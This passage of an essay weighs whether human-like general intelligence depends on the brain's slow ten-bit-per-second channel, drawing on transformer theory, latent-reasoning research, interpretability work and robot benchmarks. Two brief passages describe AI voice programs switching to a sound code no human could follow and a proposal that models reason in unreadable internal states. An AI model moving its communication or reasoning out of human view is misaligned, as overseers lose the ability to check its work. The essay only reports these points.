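A defender of the sufficiency argument can reply that it concerns only bandwidth and is consistent with a mind also needing knowledge, skills and parallel processing. That is fair, but it weakens the conclusion. The human example shows that a system can be generally intelligent while choosing and communicating at about ten bits per second, if it also has enough knowledge, skill and parallel processing. It can't show how much is enough, or that a machine with a slow channel and little else would be intelligent at all.

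The conclusion also doesn't extend to bandwidth inside a machine. To write one token, DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters, which take one byte each in the version that DeepSeek released. A single conversation at 100 tokens per second therefore requires the chips to read:

37 × 10⁹ bytes × 8 bits/byte × 100 per second ≈ 3 × 10¹³ bits/s

The model outputs only about 450 bits per second, roughly 66 billion times less than it reads from memory. Companies reduce the cost by serving many users each time the parameters are read, but fast memory remains one of the main expenses of running such models. Bandwidth can therefore be a barrier for machines, though in reading from memory rather than in producing output.

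It also doesn't follow that machines should keep their channels slow. Xie and Alanwar argue that people need a shared code because their brains have no direct connection, and that the code is slow because each listener is slow. Two machines may also need a shared code, but it need not be slow. In a demonstration from early 2025, two voice programs recognised each other as AI and switched from English to a modem-like sound code that no human could follow.

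Narrow channels can also lose useful information. A research paper leaves out failed experiments and most technical details, which suits readers who take in a few tens of bits per second. Xie and Alanwar report tests in which a package of runnable code, raw evidence and a record of what the researchers had tried replaced the paper. Accuracy on questions about the research rose from 72.4 to 93.7 per cent, and success in reproducing results rose from 57.4 to 64.4 per cent.

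### Whether narrowness helps

The philosopher Rothschild gives a reason to think that a narrow code is an advantage. He notes that half a minute of very low-quality video takes up about 2.5 megabytes, while all of *War and Peace* takes up about 3. Predicting what comes next gets harder as the number of possibilities grows. A text model chooses each token from about 100,000 options, whereas a black-and-white image of only 64 by 64 pixels has 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible forms. Language leaves out most details, which keeps the prediction problem small enough to solve. Rothschild thinks this explains why, when he wrote, only AI systems with extensive training on language could reason across many subjects.

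The pattern he describes has other possible explanations. Text was the easiest material to collect in huge amounts, and people write down their reasoning far more often than they film it. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, say that the most direct test would be to systematically compare networks trained with and without language. They predict that the networks trained without it would struggle with analogies and with understanding other minds.

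Lupyan and his co-authors also give a reason why so few bits of text can teach so much. Words store abstractions that many generations worked out. Few people could invent number words, but nearly everyone can learn them, and adults without them struggle to keep track of exact quantities even when they live among people who count. This supports both sides of the dispute. A learner can acquire powerful ideas through a slow channel, but only because other people have already largely developed them.

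Evidence from brain damage is mixed on whether thought needs a verbal code. Xie and Alanwar describe people with severe aphasia, a loss of language, who can still do algebra and reason about what others believe. Lupyan and colleagues cite other patients who do worse on reasoning tests that involve no words. They suggest that language may be necessary for acquiring some abilities but less so for using them later. Someone who does algebra without language may still do it one slow step at a time, so these cases don't show whether thought needs the slow channel.

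### Narrow channels between the parts of a network

Engineers can narrow a channel inside a neural network and see what happens. In *The Consciousness Prior* (2017), Yoshua Bengio proposed a design based partly on global workspace theory. By "consciousness" he meant conscious access and explicitly left experience aside. A network would have a large internal state, and an attention mechanism would pick a few elements of it at each step. Chevalier's *LARNN* (2018), a network design that develops the idea, gives Bengio's formula:

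cₜ = C(hₜ, cₜ₋₁, zₜ)

The small conscious state cₜ depends on the large state hₜ, the previous conscious state cₜ₋₁ and a random element zₜ. A driver's large state might include every car and shop sign in view, while her conscious state contains only "light", "red" and "brake". Bengio wanted to train the large state so that a few of its elements would always be enough for a useful statement or decision. To do this, the network would have to represent the world as separate, meaningful variables. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025), a survey of the field, describes the design as a bottleneck that favours relevant inputs and filters out distractions. Bengio's paper reported no experiments.

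Anirudh Goyal, Bengio and colleagues built a related system in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (2021). Their network consists of specialised modules that share a memory with a few slots. At each step the modules compete to write to the slots, and then every module reads them. In an ordinary transformer, the type of network behind most language models, every part can exchange information directly with every other. Linking 100 modules that way takes 9,900 one-way connections, while linking them through 8 slots takes 800 for writing and 800 for reading.

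The system did better than ordinary transformers on several small tasks, such as deciding whether three clusters of dots form an equilateral triangle. Goyal and colleagues argue that limited space encourages modules to specialise and keeps them coordinated. Because the networks were otherwise similar, this is closer to a fair comparison of narrow and wide channels than earlier arguments were. But "narrow" here refers to the number of slots. If each of 8 slots holds 256 numbers of 16 bits, the memory can pass on up to about 33,000 bits at every step.

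In *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication* (2021), Dianbo Liu, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the messages between a network's modules by replacing each one with the nearest entries in a learned list of codes. A message of eight codes from a list of 512 carries at most 72 bits. Networks with such messages often did better in situations that differed from their training, probably in part because the codes came from a fixed set, so a module never received an unfamiliar kind of message. The networks were small and the problems artificial, so the results support the idea that a narrow channel can help but do not show that general intelligence benefits from one.

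### Rereading its own words

A language model that writes a chain of thought sends its reasoning to itself through a narrow channel. Its work on each step ends with the choice of one token from a fixed vocabulary. DeepSeek-V3's vocabulary has about 129,000 entries, so a token carries at most:

log₂ 129,000 ≈ 17 bits

Just before that choice, the model's internal state at that position consists of 7,168 numbers of 16 bits each, or about 115,000 bits. In ordinary English, the chosen token conveys only 4 or 5 bits.

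Attention also connects each step to earlier ones, however. It lets each layer of the network use what lower layers computed at earlier tokens, but it can't send results back down. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, and anything the last layer computes can reach the first layer again only as a token. A model can therefore access its earlier work through a much wider channel than the token, but the narrow token channel still limits how it extends a long line of reasoning.

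Suppose someone shuffles five different cups by swapping two at a time, and a transformer has to work out where each one ends up. If it must answer immediately, it has a fixed number of layers to track any number of swaps. Most theorists believe no transformer can do this for sequences of every length, although proving this would require solving an open problem in mathematics. If the model writes down the arrangement after each swap, it only has to work out one swap at a time. Five cups have 120 possible arrangements, so writing one down takes just under 7 bits.

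William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a general result of this kind in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024). Their standard of comparison is the Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a long tape. Their central result is:

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n))

TIME(t(n)) is the set of problems that a Turing machine can solve in t(n) steps when the input has length n. CoT(t(n)) is the set that transformers can solve after writing t(n) tokens. The formula means that the second set contains the first. A few extra tokens add little to what transformers can solve, but if the number of tokens can grow as any fixed power of the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve when their number of steps can grow in the same way.

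In the proof, each token records one step of the Turing machine. A machine with 10 internal states, 4 symbols and 2 directions of movement has 80 possible steps, so a token needs only about 6.3 bits. The transformer determines what is on a given part of the tape by finding the last token that changed it. So a very narrow channel is enough for a huge range of computations if the system can reread everything it has written.

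This theorem is the strongest theoretical support for the sufficiency argument, but it doesn't limit how long the computation can take. Turing modelled his machine on a person calculating with pencil and paper, so people can carry out any such computation in principle, but testing the 13-million-digit prime would take a person some 300 million years at one operation per second. The theorem also establishes only that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them.

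In practice, chains of thought help a good deal. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google reported in 2022 that a model with 540 billion parameters solved 18 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems when it answered directly and 57 per cent when prompted with examples to write out its steps. Some of this benefit may come from the extra computation rather than the content of the tokens. Jacob Pfau, Merrill and Samuel Bowman showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) that specially trained transformers could solve certain problems after writing a row of dots, but not without them. The dots carry no information, but the network can do useful work in parallel while it processes them. They can't replace the notes about the cups, because each step in that problem depends on the result of the previous one.

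### Reasoning without words

A model could avoid the information loss from choosing a token by skipping that choice. Shibo Hao and colleagues tried this in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), with a system called Coconut. After each reasoning step, Coconut feeds the network's final internal state back in as the next input, and it returns to words only for the answer. They used GPT-2, whose smallest version has an internal state of 768 numbers, whereas a token carries at most 16 bits. They first trained the model on written steps, then replaced these with internal states a few at a time.

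Hao and colleagues compared three ways of answering (percentage correct):

| Test | No reasoning steps | Written steps | Internal states |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 16.5 | 42.9 | 34.1 |
| Logic with invented categories | 93.8 | 98.8 | 99.8 |
| Logic that requires searching many paths | 76.7 | 77.5 | 97.0 |

The wider channel helped greatly in the search problems, where the model also needed fewer steps, about 14 instead of 49. An internal state can represent several paths at once, while a written step commits the model to one. Hanlin Zhu, Hao and colleagues proved in *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) that a two-layer transformer with internal states can find out whether one point in a network of n points leads to another in as many steps as there are links in the longest of the shortest routes between points. The best method known with written steps and a fixed number of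 layers takes on the order of n² steps. For 100 points with no shortest route longer than 8 links, that is 8 steps compared with roughly 10,000.

In mathematics, however, Coconut did worse than written steps, and without the gradual training it did no better than a model that answers immediately. Zhenyi Shen and colleagues narrowed this gap in *CODI* (2025) by training one model to solve problems both with written steps and with internal ones, and to reach similar internal states just before the answer in both cases. With GPT-2, CODI did as well as written steps on the same mathematics test, using about a third as many steps.

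A wider channel also helps only if the model uses it. In *Soft Thinking* (2025), Zhen Zhang and colleagues fed models a weighted mixture of likely tokens instead of a single one, without retraining them, and reported modest gains. Wu and colleagues found in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) that models given these mixtures largely followed the most probable token and ignored the rest. The models apparently could not use the mixtures to pursue several lines of thought at once because they had been trained on one token at a time.

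In their 2026 review, Xie and Alanwar conclude that models should use language for input and output but not for internal reasoning, partly because reasoning in internal states or images has outperformed written reasoning on several tasks. They acknowledge that people can then no longer read and check the steps. The results so far suggest that the best channel width depends on the task. Search benefits from keeping many options open, while long calculations seem to benefit from settling on a definite intermediate result.

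### A workspace that nobody designed

Models that write their reasoning in words also do some of it silently. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, looked for the part of a model's internal state that it can put into words. They calculated how a small change to the state at one layer affects the final state, at the same token and at later ones, and averaged this over a thousand texts:

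J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the state at layer ℓ and h_final is the state at the last layer. The researchers multiply a state by J_ℓ, then convert the result into word scores the same way the model does before it writes. This gives a list of words that the state makes the model more likely to say now or later. Averaging removes effects that occur in only one text. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table of derivatives like J_ℓ.

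In one test, the researchers asked the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appeared in the lens at the middle layers, though it was in neither the question nor the answer. When they swapped the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, these swaps produced the expected answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successive layers of Claude Opus 4.5.

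These word patterns account for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the network's internal states. When Gurnee and colleagues split the representation of a concept into word patterns and everything else, the word patterns held only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation. Yet swapping in another concept's word patterns put that concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped everything else.

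About 25 word patterns are active at a time, but many belong to the same idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of those it had already read were present at any point, and only one or two at any single layer. If the vocabulary has 100,000 entries, specifying six of them takes about 90 bits, which is several times what a token can carry but very little compared with the full internal state.

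Much of what the model does bypasses this narrow stage. In one experiment, researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" there while the model worked on a Spanish passage. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. With the strongest word patterns fully suppressed, the model could still judge grammar and pick answers out of a text, but its accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell to nearly zero.

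Suppressing the word patterns also lowered the model's score on a trivia test, so Anthropic's summary for general readers oversimplifies when it lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve those patterns. Suppression hurt mathematics much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

The experiments support the weaker form of the sufficiency argument. A narrow stage carries much of the model's silent reasoning, and nobody designed the network to have one. But the stage depends on a far larger system that supplies its contents and acts on them. For example, when "France" enters the stage, the model can produce the country's capital, language or continent only because it has stored them elsewhere.

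The comparison with the human workspace is looser. The lens finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, so whatever it finds will look like words. Within one step, the model has no loops like those that sustain a thought in the brain. It also doesn't have to keep its past thoughts in the narrow stage, because attention can retrieve earlier states exactly, whereas human working memory fades within seconds. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, say the study changed partly in response to questions they asked during several rounds of discussion with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey. Gurnee and colleagues found the stage even in a model that had only learned to predict text, but they don't know how early in training it appears or whether small models have one.

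## The argument that machines must compute as brains do

A typical neuron in the cortex fires a few times per second, and each spike carries about 2 bits. Zheng and Meister point out that this one cell therefore transmits around 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person does when she types. The brain has about 86 billion neurons. The replication argument goes from this mismatch to a requirement for machines:

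1. The brain uses billions of neurons to choose a few bits per second.
2. No known explanation accounts for so many neurons.
3. So the brain must compute in some way that nobody yet understands.
4. General intelligence is impossible without that way of computing.
5. So a machine has to compute as the brain does to match people.

Zheng and Meister support only the first two claims, and they make the second only about the inner brain. They ask whether neuroscientists have missed some principle of brain design, but they don't say that machines need it. They also predict that machines will excel at every human task simply because computing power keeps growing, which would make little sense if machines first had to copy an unknown principle.

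Two other papers support the later claims, though neither defends the whole argument. Knight (2025) claims to prove in *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer* that the brain doesn't compute as ordinary computers do. Qureshi, Sapkota and colleagues (2025) write in *Thinking Beyond Tokens*, a review of research on artificial general intelligence, that such intelligence must arise from "integrated perception, embodiment, and grounded reasoning, not scale alone".

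### Small circuits in a large brain

The neuron count is puzzling only if the inner brain could do its work with few neurons. Zheng and Meister give three examples to show that it could.

The first is a model of decision-making by the neuroscientist Xiao-Jing Wang. In the experiments behind it, a monkey watches moving dots and decides which of two directions most of them are moving in. Wang's circuit has two groups of neurons, one for each answer, which collect evidence and suppress each other until one wins. The circuit reproduces many features of the monkeys' choices with only 2,000 model neurons. Zheng and Meister say that hundreds of such circuits would fit into a square millimetre of cortex. Their own figure for the visual cortex, 100,000 neurons in half a square millimetre, gives about 100, which is still a lot.

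Their next example is AlexNet, a network from 2012 that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. It uses 650,000 units, as many as there are neurons in a few square millimetres of cortex, to reduce an image of 1.2 million bits to a 10-bit answer. The comparison slightly favours AlexNet, because it reuses the same connection strengths across the image and a brain can't. But 650,000 neurons with 7,000 synapses each would have more than 4 billion synapses, enough for each of AlexNet's roughly 700 million multiplications per image to have its own.

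The last example is a whole animal. A fruit fly has fewer than 200,000 neurons, and with them it flies through turbulent air, follows smells, courts and fights. A prefrontal cortex with a billion neurons could hold many copies of each:

| Example | Neurons or units | Copies in a billion neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Wang's decision circuit | 2,000 | 500,000 |
| Fruit fly | under 200,000 | over 5,000 |
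| AlexNet | 650,000 | about 1,500 |

These examples show that many single tasks take little computation, but they are much weaker evidence that general ability does too. Wang's circuit chooses between two answers to one question, and nothing in it represents what the question is. A person doing the same experiment understands the instructions, can reverse the rule when asked, and can judge the colour of the dots instead. Her throughput reflects only the answer she gives, but her neurons must be able to handle every question she might get.

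Half a million decision circuits are too few for a person to have a separate one for each kind of question she can answer. Someone who can compare 1,000 kinds of things in 1,000 respects, such as size, age or price, can answer a million kinds of question. A separate circuit for each would take 2 billion neurons, twice the number in her prefrontal cortex. Brains presumably reuse circuits instead, and nobody knows how many neurons that takes. A small output can also take a lot of work to produce, as with a primality test, which outputs a single bit.

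The unexplained part of the brain also has far fewer than 86 billion neurons. Knight cites counts that put 69 billion of them in the cerebellum and 16 billion in the cortex. Zheng and Meister accept that the outer brain needs its neurons for perception and movement, and Sauerbrei and Pruszynski's objection about unconscious control supports this. Meister says there is no useful theory of the prefrontal cortex, which is only part of the inner brain and has just over 1 per cent of the brain's neurons.

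### Noise and spare neurons

Zheng and Meister reject two possible explanations for why the brain needs so many neurons. The first is that each neuron is unreliable. Averaging n independent signals reduces their noise by a factor of √n, so 100 noisy neurons could match one that is ten times as precise. The second is that the brain keeps duplicates in case some neurons die.

Single neurons are quite precise. One fibre of the optic nerve can signal to within a millisecond when the pattern it responds to arrives. One neuron in a monkey's cortex can distinguish two stimuli as well as the whole monkey does. Some apparent noise in a neuron's firing may be a signal about something the experimenter can't control, such as an itch on the monkey's head.

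The brain shows little sign of duplicate neurons either. Many types of neuron in the fruit fly exist in just two copies, one on each side of the brain. In the primate retina, just one neuron of each type covers any given point of the visual field, with very little overlap. A small stroke in the visual cortex can leave a person blind in part of the visual field, which wouldn't happen if other neurons could take over.

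This is good evidence about flies and vision, but the puzzle concerns the prefrontal cortex. Some people have lost large parts of it and still score normally on intelligence tests, although their planning and judgement often suffer. That might mean that the prefrontal cortex has spare neurons, or that the tests don't measure what the lost neurons did. Zheng and Meister also say, when they discuss memory, that the brain has room for "massive redundancy" in its synapses. Every neuron could still be different despite that redundancy, but it makes waste harder to dismiss as part of the answer.

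### Thousands of microtasks

Zheng and Meister offer their own explanation, which they call very speculative. Everyday behaviour consists of many brief "microtasks", and people switch between them as fast as they can move their eyes. Making tea takes 45 microtasks. A driver looks at the road, the dashboard and the mirrors in turn and does something different with each view. The Speed Cards champion sees about four cards per second and has to recognise each one, store it and fit it into the story he uses to remember the order.

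Each microtask needs specific information from the senses and its own connection to the muscles. Zheng and Meister suggest that the billions of neurons in the inner brain may set up and switch these connections. The prefrontal cortex might contain thousands of small modules, each for one microtask, much as the primary visual cortex has a module for each patch of the image. If each module had 100,000 neurons, as the visual modules do, a billion neurons would be enough for 10,000 modules.

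Neuroscientists could easily have missed such modules. They often train an animal to make the same choice between two stimuli over and over, and then find that two or three variables describe most of the activity in its prefrontal cortex. Zheng and Meister imagine researchers who study the visual cortex by showing an animal only a large propeller that sometimes reverses direction. These researchers would also find that two variables describe most of the activity, and would never discover that each neuron responds to its own small part of the scene. Neuroscientists could avoid this mistake by recording from the inner brain while an animal switches rapidly between natural tasks.

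The conjecture is compatible with the ten-bit figure. Choosing one of 10,000 modules takes about 13 bits, so three completely unpredictable switches per second would carry about 40 bits per second, within the range of the slow channel. In a familiar activity like making tea, the next step is mostly predictable, so the rate would be far lower. The experiment in which people learned to sort cars fits the conjecture less well. After long practice, the sorting depended less on the prefrontal cortex, the opposite of what we would expect if the modules for practised microtasks were there.

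If the conjecture is right, it removes the reason to think the brain computes in an unknown way. Engineers know how to route signals between specialised circuits. Most layers of DeepSeek-V3 contain 256 small networks, known as experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token, so the model uses only a small part of its parameters at a time. Its designers did this to save computation, not to imitate the prefrontal cortex. The brain's routing may well be more flexible, but a large system that is mostly idle at any moment and produces little output isn't mysterious in itself.

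The fact that nobody has explained how the brain works is therefore weak evidence that it works on unknown principles. Neuroscientists may lack the recordings they need to see that it uses familiar ones.

### The same gap in a fly

Fruit flies also have a gap between the information their neurons carry and the information in their behavior, so the gap isn't a sign of general intelligence. In Zheng and Meister's calculation, a fly's turning carried only 0.62 bits per second, about a hundredth of the rate of a single visual neuron. A human typist's output roughly matches the rate of one of her cortical neurons, so by this comparison the fly has the larger gap.

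The fly's figure is rough. Researchers measured the neuron in blowflies, which are larger than fruit flies, and the calculation covers only turning. But suppose a free fly controlled all six ways in which a body can move through space (three directions and three rotations), each at the same rate:

6 × 0.62 ≈ 3.7 bits/s

That is still far less than one neuron carries. Zheng and Meister found no attempt to measure the throughput of a whole fly, so this is the best estimate available.

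A large number of neurons per bit per second doesn't indicate human-level intelligence either. Someone who defends the replication argument might point out that a person has 8.6 billion neurons for each bit per second, 27,000 times as many as a fly, which has about 320,000. But an African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, mostly in its cerebellum, and there is no reason to think its throughput is higher, so its ratio is probably even larger.

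Zheng and Meister suggest that each species may be just fast enough for the world it lives in. People manage with ten bits per second because their ancestors lived where threats and opportunities changed slowly. Snails manage with less, and their slowness becomes fatal only in faster surroundings, such as a road. On this view, the low rate reflects how quickly an animal has to act and is little evidence of how intelligent it is.

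### A claimed proof that the brain isn't a digital computer

Knight's paper is a preprint, which means that its author circulated it before peer review. It reaches the conclusion that the brain computes in an unfamiliar way by a different route, starting from experience instead of behaviour. Knight divides experience into frames, 15 per second, and estimates how many bits it takes to specify what a person can consciously distinguish in each:

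| Sense | Bits per frame |
|---|---|
| Touch | 150,000 |
| Vision | 25,000 |
| Hearing | 320 |
| Smell | 40 |
| Taste | 40 |

Knight rounds the total of 175,400 up to 200,000. A century contains 47.3 billion frames, so a lifetime of experience amounts to:

200,000 bits × 4.73 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 9.46 × 10¹⁵ bits

Knight estimates the brain's capacity by multiplying 86 billion neurons by 7,000 synapses each and 4.7 bits per synapse, which gives 2.8 × 10¹⁵ bits. This capacity is too small by a factor of 3.4. Knight concludes that either experience doesn't come entirely from the brain, the brain uses some non-classical mechanism, perhaps a quantum one, or the estimates of its capacity are badly wrong.

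The argument requires the brain to hold every frame at once. Knight argues that it must, because experience depends on history. A sip of red wine would surprise someone who had been drinking white, but not someone who had been drinking red. Knight infers that specifying an experience takes all the frames before it, even those the person has forgotten.

That doesn't follow. Suppose a machine watches a million coin tosses and has a lamp that is on whenever the number of heads so far is odd. Changing any single toss would change the lamp, so its state depends on the entire history. Yet the machine has to store only one bit, which it flips each time it sees heads. In general, a system can respond to its whole past with a memory of fixed size:

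Mₙ = u(Mₙ₋₁, Sₙ)

S is the current frame, M is the memory and u is the rule that updates M. To be surprised by the red wine, the drinker needs to remember that her glass held white wine, but she doesn't need to store every sip or every moment since birth.

Knight's numbers are also unreliable. Knight divides the estimates for vision and hearing by ten to allow for redundancy, but not the one for touch, although most of a person's skin feels much the same from one fifteenth of a second to the next. Dividing touch by ten as well leaves about 40,000 bits per frame, or 1.9 × 10¹⁵ bits over a lifetime, which fits into the brain by Knight's own measure. Knight also cites Landauer for the claim that a lifetime's memory holds 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ bits, but Landauer's estimate was at least 10,000 times smaller.

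Even a correct version would not be an obstacle to machines, because the 9.46 × 10¹⁵ bits are about 1,200 terabytes, which fit on some fifty large hard drives. Knight's paper therefore does not support the replication argument.

### Whether a different design could do the same work

Even if the brain computes in a way nobody understands, a machine would have to copy it only if no other way leads to general intelligence. Many philosophers think that minds don't depend on one kind of mechanism, an idea known as multiple realisability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives the common example that very different physical states could all be the same pain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* describes a hypothetical case in which pain goes with one type of physical state in a human and another in a Martian or a robot.

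The Martian is hypothetical, so the example can only make the idea plausible. For two mechanisms to count as different, Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, requires the physical systems to be "relevantly different". Two corkscrews that differ only in colour don't qualify, but a plain corkscrew and one with levers do.

This condition matters because a computer could simulate a brain neuron by neuron. It would have no living cells, but it would compute as the brain does, so a defender of the replication argument could accept it. Refuting the argument requires showing that different ways of computing, not just different materials, can produce the same ability. This has happened for single abilities. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess by searching through far more positions than he could have considered. There is no finished example for general intelligence, but systems that don't imitate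 the brain in detail have produced recent results on unfamiliar games and research-level mathematics. Each such result reduces the number of tasks that might require the brain's way of computing.

One might answer that these systems succeed because they already copy the brain, and artificial neural networks did develop from a theory of neurons. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) traces them to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described each neuron as a logic device that is either on or off. Image-recognition networks like AlexNet also repeat the same circuit across the whole image, a design borrowed from the visual system.

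How much this helps the argument depends on what "copying" means. If a simplified neuron model from 1943 is close enough, machines already compute as brains do and need nothing new to satisfy the argument. If machines must also have spikes, hundreds of cell types and the brain's own way of learning, the success of networks without these features is evidence against the argument. Quanta Magazine suggests, more weakly and more plausibly, that engineers could learn how to improve AI from the brain's diversity and complexity.

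### Limits that machines don't share

*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) gives a reason to expect that machines could be intelligent in a different way from people. People have limited time to learn, a single brain of fixed capacity, and no way to copy its contents to another. Griffiths, a psychologist and computer scientist at Princeton University, traces much of what seems special about human thought to these three limits.

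People learn quickly because even a long life provides less than a million hours of experience, and anyone who had needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not have survived. People break problems into parts because their brains can't work through all the possibilities. They need language and teaching because they can't copy knowledge directly from one brain to another. Machines can learn from many lifetimes of data, use more processors and copy what one of them has learned to all the others.

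Griffiths therefore holds that forming subgoals "is not a necessary part of intelligence". With enough computing power, a machine could plan all the way to the final goal. Go experts have found some moves by AI systems alien because they could see no purpose behind them. Human experts solve a Rubik's cube in about 50 moves, using subgoals such as finishing one side, but no position needs more than 20.

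The cube also shows where this reasoning goes too far. Griffiths writes that a gigantic lookup table stores the shortest solutions. But a table with one byte for each of the 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements would fill 43 million terabytes, so practical programs search for a solution instead. A well-known method by Herbert Kociemba, who helped to prove the 20-move limit, uses a subgoal: it first brings the cube into a restricted set of arrangements that are easier to solve, and then solves it from there. Kociemba's program needs a subgoal because its computing is limited too.

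Every machine has limits, so machines may well end up with some of the same tricks as people. But engineers don't have to get those tricks from the brain. Kociemba, for example, found his subgoal in the mathematics of Rubik's Cube. Some features of human thought may also come from limits that machines can avoid. People may do one thing at a time because of interference within a single brain, and if so, copying that feature would give a machine a workaround for a problem it need not have.

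Griffiths expects machines to resemble people most when they face all three limits at once. Griffiths gives the example of a space probe that must make its own decisions with little power and only a slow, delayed connection to Earth. Most machines are less constrained because they can use a data centre or get help.

### Bodies and brains

Another defence of the replication argument draws on theories of embodied cognition, according to which thinking grows out of perceiving and acting in the world and can't be separated from it. Qureshi and colleagues take this view from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. They write that a child learns to catch a ball by moving through space, whereas a language model can neither perceive nor act. They conclude that predicting text will never lead to general intelligence, however large the models become.

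In 2025 they listed abstraction and goal-directed behaviour among the things such models struggle with. That claim has held up poorly, because GPT-6 Astra, which has no body, has shown on ARC-AGI-3 that it can work out the goals of unfamiliar games. Their doubts about physical skills have held up better.

Jiang uses the body to explain the puzzle rather than to set a requirement. Brains and bodies evolved together, and perception was originally useful because it guided action. The spinal cord, the cerebellum and the sense of touch work out the details of each action a person chooses. Ten bits per second then seems "less unusual", because it measures only the most compressed part of a much larger loop. This is a good explanation for the neurons that control movement, but it doesn't explain why the prefrontal cortex needs a billion neurons.

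Even if embodied cognition is right, it constrains what a machine must be connected to, not how it must compute. A robot with cameras and arms has a body whatever kind of program controls it. The approach that Qureshi and colleagues recommend also borrows only loosely from the brain. It includes symbolic logic and groups of AI programs that divide up the work, neither of which imitates neurons.

### Moravec's paradox

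In the 1980s Hans Moravec, who later estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, noticed that computers could do well at things people find hard, such as intelligence tests and draughts, but couldn't see or move as well as a one-year-old child. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution had hundreds of millions of years to perfect perception and movement, while abstract reasoning is recent and seems difficult only because people are bad at it.

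The paradox is the best evidence that brains do something machines still can't match, but it fits poorly with the ten-bits-per-second puzzle. The outer brain handles perception and movement, and Zheng and Meister think they can explain its neurons. The unexplained inner brain handles planning and reasoning, where machines have advanced fastest. If intelligence required an unknown principle in the prefrontal cortex, one would expect machines to have more trouble with mathematics than with folding towels.

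The pattern still held in 2026. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) reports that a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds at a competition in Beijing, faster than any human has. The year before, the fastest robot took more than 20 seconds. But Karol Hausman, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, says in the same article that picking up a can of Coke is "very, very difficult".

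### How well robots use their hands

Robots now do well at tasks they have trained for. *RealDexUMI* (2026) describes a wearable device that records people's hand movements so that robots can learn from them. On eight real tasks, including inserting a plug and picking tea, the trained robot succeeded in 88.75 per cent of trials, compared with 70 per cent without touch sensing.

How a robot represents a task also makes a big difference to its performance. *Dexterous Point Policy* (2026) compares three systems that learned from the same human demonstrations. The system it introduces picked up and placed objects in 81.7 per cent of attempts, while the other two succeeded in 4.2 and 0.8 per cent. With new objects, the best system succeeded in 76.7 per cent of attempts.

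Factory work can be similarly predictable. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* describes a ten-month pilot in 2025 in which a humanoid robot made by the company Figure loaded sheet metal at a BMW plant. It moved over 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, or roughly one every 50 seconds.

Homes are harder for robots. In September 2026 Figure sent robots into 30 homes that were not used in their training, to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. The robots completed the whole task in 56 per cent of trials. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* reports that these are the company's own figures and have not been independently peer reviewed. Figure says that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved.

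Tests with a wider range of tasks give lower scores. *Evo-DexBench* (2026) tries six control programs on 30 tasks for robot hands. The best succeeded in 24.4 per cent of attempts, and none exceeded 15 per cent on the tasks that test whether skills carry over to related problems. Most of the programs scored below 4 per cent on long sequences of actions. An article from April, ZDNet Korea's *Smart humanoid robots, beginners at housework* (2026), cites Stanford University's AI Index for a success rate of about 12 per cent on household tasks:

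| Test | Tasks | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| *RealDexUMI* | eight trained tasks | 88.75 |
| *Dexterous Point Policy* | picking and placing, new objects | 76.7 |
| *Dexterous Point Policy* | manipulation and tool use | 63.9 |
| Figure's trial | three chores in 30 new homes | 56 |
| *Evo-DexBench*, best program | 30 tasks for robot hands | 24.4 |
| AI Index, from ZDNet Korea | household tasks | about 12 |

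The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but success clearly drops as the tasks become more varied and less familiar. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which presents 42 simulated and 18 real tasks, likewise describes current programs as fragile outside the conditions they trained for. The paper lists poor spatial precision and weak reasoning about sequences in time among the causes. One task, easy for most people, is to remember an object that has disappeared on a conveyor belt and later pick out a matching one.

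Better hardware alone won't close the gap between robots and people. Understanding AI notes that Tesla's humanoids served drinks at an event in 2024, apparently because people were controlling them remotely. A human brain could do the job through the robots' bodies, but their own software couldn't. This is as close as the robot evidence comes to supporting the replication argument, because the robots' shortcoming was in their computing.

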